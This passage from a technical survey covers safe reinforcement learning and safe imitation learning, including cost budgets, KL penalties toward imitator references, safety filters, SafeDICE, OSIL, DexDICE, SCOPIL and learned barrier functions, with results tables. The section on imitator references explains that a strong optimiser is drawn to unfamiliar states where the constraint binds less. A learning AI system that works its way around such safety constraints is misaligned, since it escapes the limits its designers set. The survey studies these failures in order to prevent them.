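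The limit applies to the average, so, as with any such limit, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. If 10% of responses are harmful and score 5, and the rest score −1, the average is −0.4, which a limit of zero permits. The cost model can also misjudge unfamiliar responses, and then the learner's only protection is its closeness to the reference model.

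### When the reference is only an imitator

That protection may fail in unfamiliar situations as well. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to what a trusted person would do is very different from staying close to a model that *predicts* what the person would do. A good predictor is uncertain about situations it has no record of, so it gives some probability to many actions, including ones the person would never take.

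Suppose the courier has never encountered a flooded underpass but would certainly turn back at one. A robot that drove in would have an infinite divergence from the courier. But an imitator trained on the courier's record has no evidence either way and might give each choice a probability of one half. Driving in would then add only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the robot's divergence from the imitator, and this penalty will not stop the robot if a large reward is on the other side.

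The learner also has some influence over which situations it meets. If it can reach a state unlike anything in the record, the imitator will constrain its next actions less, so a strong optimiser has an incentive to go there. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem matters in practice, although they thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure.

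The distance is measured from the wrong policy, so making the penalty-free distance smaller does not solve the problem. Their proposed alternative uses the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it. In one plausible model, the courier always turns back at the underpass, so the cautious imitator gives driving in a probability of zero, and driving in would make the divergence infinite again. The robot has to turn back or ask the courier. This restores the protection, but it requires a mentor who is still available to answer and a list of models that includes one close enough to the truth.

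## Adding constraints to an imitator

A learner that follows a reward can depart from a bad mentor's behaviour once it knows the budget. An imitator only tries to match its mentor, so it repeats the mentor's unsafe habits and adds copying errors. Designers can keep imitation as the goal and add a safety requirement. How they add it depends on whether they can write the constraint down, can only identify examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, or have only a record of the mentor's behaviour.

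### Penalty or filter

Suppose someone can say which actions are safe in every state. The simplest option is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. If the courier drives past a school at 10 km/h and the limit is 6, the robot chooses its speed $v$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-10)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,[v-6]_+^2$$

The best speed is $6 + 4/(1+\lambda)$, which is 8 km/h for $\lambda = 1$, 6.4 for $\lambda = 9$ and 6.04 for $\lambda = 99$, but it never reaches 6. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) proves this in general for squared penalties. The penalty has no slope at the edge of the safe set, so it can't offset the pull of the mentor's unsafe action there. A larger weight also requires smaller training steps, which slows learning.

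A safety filter avoids this compromise by replacing each unsafe action with a safe one, often the nearest. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, count an action as safe if the car would still have some manoeuvre afterwards, such as an emergency brake, that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do. They can't test every action, so they test a sample and extend the results to nearby actions. For example, if an action leaves a margin of 2 metres, and changing the steering by one unit can reduce the margin by at most 10 metres, every action within 0.2 units is also safe.

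The filter makes the car safe even if engineers add it only after training, provided the model behind it is right. But the car may then imitate the mentor badly, because the filter pushes it into states it never learned to handle. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error can then grow with the square of the episode length, but only linearly if the filter was also active in training. On recorded highway traffic, their imitator with a built-in filter performed nearly as well as unconstrained imitators.

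Cao and Borrelli point out that a guarantee about filtered actions doesn't carry over to the network that proposed them, so that guarantee doesn't apply if the filter is removed after training.

### Alternating imitation and correction

Cao and Borrelli want a network that is safe without a filter. Their method, interleaved projected gradient descent, uses the filter as a teacher during training.

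1. The network takes one gradient step toward the mentor's recorded actions.
2. For a set of training states, the filter finds the safe action closest to the network's current one.
3. The network takes a gradient step toward these safe actions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then returns to step 1. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Suppose an imitation step raises the robot's speed from 6 to 6.4 km/h, and each safety step halves the excess over 6. After eight safety steps, the speed is about 6.002 km/h. The courier's speed doesn't affect those steps, so the robot doesn't settle on a compromise as it does with a penalty.

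A single network produces the actions for all states, so correcting one action also shifts others. If the filter chose its safe actions once per round, the network might be unable to produce them all and could get stuck outside the safe set. Recomputing them before every safety step removes this obstacle. Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions on the training states then become safe in the limit, provided each safety step moves them consistently toward the safe set. The distance from the best safe imitation is eventually at most

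$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_*$$

where $d_*$ is the distance of the mentor's actions from the safe set, and $\kappa$ and $\kappa_S$ measure how far the imitation and safety steps stray from their intended directions. The bound requires $\kappa + \kappa_S < 1$. Nothing in the proof covers states outside the training set.

The method was tested on a simulated racing car. The mentor was a planning program that labelled states through DAgger. The car committed a violation if it left the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

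| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Mentor with a run-time filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered mentor | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

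The interleaved driver was as fast as the plain imitator and far safer. Its seven violations came from two of the six training runs. The driver cloned from the filtered mentor still had violations in 6.7% of episodes, so training on safe labels was not enough to make it safe. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made the penalised driver slower and less safe, with violations in 20.7% of episodes.

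The proof doesn't explain this success, since Cao and Borrelli state that racing lies outside the conditions of their theorem. Only about 7% of the states in the safety steps needed a correction, and roughly nine-tenths of the resulting change affected states that needed none. The improvement came instead from the data. A plain imitator trained from scratch had violations in 3.6% of episodes when it used the states collected by an interleaved run, compared with 30.6% when it used those from a plain run. The safety steps apparently steered the car early on toward states where the mentor's labels were safer to copy.

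The method doesn't protect the car while it learns. Training took 300 epochs, and before epoch 90 nearly every unfiltered test episode contained a violation, whichever method the car used. Cao and Borrelli recommend a run-time filter as a fallback even for the finished network.

Designers can also apply the correction to the network's weights. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), the mentor was an aggressive, noisy and deliberately harmful controller. A known safe controller supplied a measure of stability, and the method projected away any update that would have reduced stability too much. The learner moved toward the mentor's behaviour without becoming unstable.

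### Removing unsafe behaviour from the target

People can often recognise when someone breaks a constraint, even if they can't write the constraint down. For example, they can pick out recordings of drivers running red lights. To use such examples, researchers change the usual objective of imitation, which here is to minimise $\text{KL}(q^{\pi}\,\|\,q^{m})$, the divergence between the occupancy measures of the learner and the mentor.

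Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, change the target $q^m$. Their learner has a few recordings labelled as non-preferred and many unlabelled ones that mix safe and unsafe behaviour. With $q^U$ and $q^N$ for the occupancy measures of the unlabelled and non-preferred recordings, and $\alpha$ for the unsafe share of the unlabelled ones, the new target is

$$\frac{q^{U} - \alpha\, q^{N}}{1-\alpha}$$

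Suppose the unlabelled record shows fast trips on 50% of mornings, and half of that record comes from reckless couriers who go fast on 90% of mornings. The rest must then come from couriers who go fast on (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9)/0.5 = 10% of mornings. The robot imitates this second group, learning entirely from recordings.

Real drivers rarely fall into two neat groups, as Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object. If some couriers go fast on 60% of mornings, subtracting the 90% couriers leaves them in the target. OSIL therefore learns a cost function. It compares pairs of trajectories, one non-preferred ($\tau_N$) and one unlabelled ($\tau_U$), and trains the total cost $C$ so that the non-preferred one is probably worse:

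$$\Pr(\tau_N \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the unlabelled set also contains unsafe trajectories. But non-preferred trajectories have a higher cost on average, and this difference was enough in the experiments. The learner then clones the unlabelled recordings with a penalty on its expected future cost. The penalty's weight rises when the learner's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones.

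On six simulated tasks, OSIL's policies were about 2.8 times safer than those of the best competing method, and nearly as safe as those of a constrained learner that was given the true rewards and costs. On most tasks, SafeDICE did about as badly as cloning the whole unlabelled set. In one task, OSIL did worse as the number of non-preferred examples fell from 50 to 5. It also relies on the unlabelled recordings earning high reward, since it has no other evidence of what the task is. Burnwal and colleagues start from a CMDP with a budget, but the loss they finally minimise doesn't include it, so the designer can make the policy more or less cautious but can't specify an expected cost of, say, 0.3.

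*UNIQ* (2024) instead trains the learner to avoid the bad examples by maximising its distance from an undesired policy, using unlabelled recordings to help estimate that distance. But distance from bad behaviour is not enough to identify good behaviour. For example, if a courier with the undesired policy goes fast on 90% of mornings, the policy furthest from it is to always go slow.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, therefore combine attraction and repulsion:

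$$\min_{\pi}\; w\,\text{KL}\left(q^{\pi}\,\|\,q^{G}\right) - (1-w)\,\text{KL}\left(q^{\pi}\,\|\,q^{B}\right)$$

The learner generates its own good and bad examples, which have occupancy measures $q^G$ and $q^B$. It starts with a trained policy, acts, and sorts the resulting trajectories. Good ones earn a high reward within the cost limit, and bad ones exceed the limit or earn too little. If nobody can measure the cost, a person who can tell which trajectories broke the constraint can sort them.

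If a policy never produces a trajectory whose cost is above the limit, its average cost can't exceed the limit. Hoang and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for a version of their objective has this property, provided that some policy can avoid all the bad trajectories. However, like other limits on single episodes, this rule is stricter than a budget on expected cost, so the delivery robot would learn "always slow".

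That matters less over long episodes with many small costs. On six simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 18, the method earned more reward than the other constrained learners while staying within the limit. Versions that learned from only good or only bad examples did worse. But the method wasn't meant to be safe from the first episode, since its starting policy had trained under a limit of 28, which gave it more unsafe examples to learn from. The method also fails if the learner rarely produces a trajectory within the limit.

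### A careful mentor and a fast one

Demonstrations that are both safe and fast are hard to collect, but designers may be able to collect safe ones and fast ones separately. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses one expert trained for reward and another for safety. A score compares the learner's distance from the two sets of demonstrations. While the learner meets its constraint, it follows the reward expert. When it struggles to meet the constraint, the method uses the score to tighten the constraint and steer the learner toward the safety expert. The learner must practice in the environment and observe both reward and cost.

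Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, need neither signal and no practice. Their learner matches the fast mentor's occupancy measure $q^P$ but may use only pairs of state and action that the careful mentor also uses:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \text{KL}\left(q^{\pi}\,\|\,q^{P}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^{\pi}(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } q^{S}(s,a) = 0$$

Here $q^S$ is the careful mentor's occupancy measure. The constraint limits where the learner may go, but not how often it goes there. An earlier approach adds up the divergences from both mentors, which makes the learner copy the careful mentor's slowness as well as its safety.

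The difference can also work against safety. Suppose the fast courier takes the crowded route on 80% of mornings and the careful one takes it on 10%. A robot that gives equal weight to the two divergences takes it on 40% of mornings. DexDICE's constraint permits both routes, so the robot takes the crowded one on 80% of mornings, well above the budget of 0.3. The method suits rules about what an agent must never do, and Seo and colleagues assume that everything the careful mentor does is safe at any frequency.

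A classifier scores how typical each recorded action is of the careful mentor. The method sets the cut-off to reject just under 1% of the careful mentor's own actions. It then clones the recordings, giving more weight to accepted actions that resemble the fast mentor's.

Seo and colleagues tested this on 38 simulated tasks with ten recordings from each mentor and a large unlabelled set. They chose the recordings by their true rewards and costs, but the learner never saw those rewards or costs. Each table entry gives the average return, then the average cost, scaled so that 1 is the limit. For closeness to both mentors, the table shows the safer of two versions.

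| Tasks | Cloning the fast mentor | Closeness to both mentors | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.46 / 1.99 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.57 / 1.47 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.76 / 1.68 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Tasks within the cost limit | 5 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 31 of 38 |

DexDICE was no safer than the version that stayed close to both mentors, but it had the highest return of any safe method on 19 tasks, compared with 9 for that version. With only two careful recordings, DexDICE could no longer estimate the safe region reliably.

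DexDICE also learned to drive a wheeled robot from recordings of a person steering it past two obstacles. It reached the goal in all ten trials, in 16.9 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy trained to copy the careful runs took 36.0 seconds, reached the goal eight times, and was too close on 3.8% of steps. Ten trials are too few to rule out occasional failures by DexDICE.

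Under assumptions about the classifier and the data, Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. The real policy can still leave the permitted region because it draws actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. Correcting each action at run time makes this less likely but can't always prevent it, because some states may have no permitted action.

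### Constraints that stay implicit

SCOPIL, the algorithm in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, keeps the learner close to a safe mentor and never models the constraint. It is by Papadopoulos and Vouros, who also developed SafeQIL. The learner receives a reward for the task and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} + \text{entropy}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}\left(\pi^m\,\|\,\pi\right) \le \delta$$

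where the learner measures the divergence in the mentor's recorded states. Two multipliers change during training, so the authors speak of *double* dual gradient descent. One works like the price on cost and rises when the learner strays too far from the mentor. The other controls the entropy, or randomness, of the policy.

The order of the policies in the divergence matters. If the robot takes a route on 10% of mornings that the courier never takes, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^m)$ is infinite, but $\text{KL}(\pi^m\,\|\,\pi)$ may be only about 0.105. SCOPIL uses the second because a learner can estimate it from recordings, although it penalizes the learner less for doing things the mentor never does.

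Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL on a game where the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing a line or a circle. After 40 demonstrations, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for the constraint inference method of Malik and colleagues and 1.99 for a learner with no constraint. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71. The test games started from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they show little about how SCOPIL performs in new situations. Papadopoulos and Vouros leave hard constraints during training to future work.

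Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn from records of the states a mentor visited, without its actions. They look for a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and which may shrink only gradually:

$$h(s') - h(s) \ge -\alpha\,h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after $s$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a car at $h = 1$ may drop to 0.9 in the next step, then to 0.81, and so on. It can approach zero, the edge of the safe region, but not cross it.

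To find $h$, they modify adversarial imitation, which matches occupancy measures by training a classifier to distinguish the mentor's behaviour from the learner's and training the learner to be mistaken for the mentor. Their classifier must have the form $h(s') - h(s) + \alpha h(s)$, so it scores a move by how well the move satisfies the barrier condition. Training treats everything the mentor did as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, and the classifier can score a safe detour as dangerous because no mentor took it.

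They added the barrier to GAIL, which trains a policy, and to MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. After training in simulation, the methods steered a small robot car past obstacles in places that were not part of the training.

| Method | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the real car | Goal reached on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
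| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The barrier eliminated collisions in these tests, but the car reached its goal in only one of 20 trials, which is too rarely to be useful. In simulation, MPAIL also earned more reward without the barrier (0.455 against 0.338), and a third method, AIRL, had no collisions even without a barrier. The learners kept colliding during training, and Vishwakarma and colleagues do not prove that a learned $h$ satisfies the barrier condition everywhere.

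### Who has to know what

| Approach | What someone must supply | Safety during learning | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | The safe actions | None | The excess shrinks as the weight grows |
| Interleaved training | The safe actions | None without a filter | Safe actions on the training states, under conditions that failed in racing |
| Run-time filter | A model of the environment and a fallback manoeuvre | Yes, while the filter is on | Every filtered action is safe, if the model is right |
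| SafeDICE and OSIL | Unsafe recordings and many unlabelled ones | The learner doesn't act | For OSIL, a bound on lost reward but not on cost |
| Hoang and colleagues | Rewards and a verdict on each trajectory | None | The ideal policy is within the limit |
| Safe CoR | Two mentors, reward and cost | Not guaranteed | No bound on violations |
| DexDICE | Two mentors and unlabelled recordings | The learner doesn't act | The ideal policy avoids the unsafe region |
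| SCOPIL | A safe mentor and a reward | Not guaranteed | Cost near the mentor's if the policies are close |
| Learned barrier | The states a safe mentor visited | None | No bound on collisions |

Only the filter protects people around a robot that is still learning, and it requires the most knowledge in advance. The offline methods do no harm in training because they never act, so the policy is first tested when the robot is deployed. In the benchmarks, researchers could measure how safe these policies were because the simulators recorded the true cost. A designer who chose an offline method because nobody could write a cost function has no such record and has to judge the policy's safety by watching the robot.
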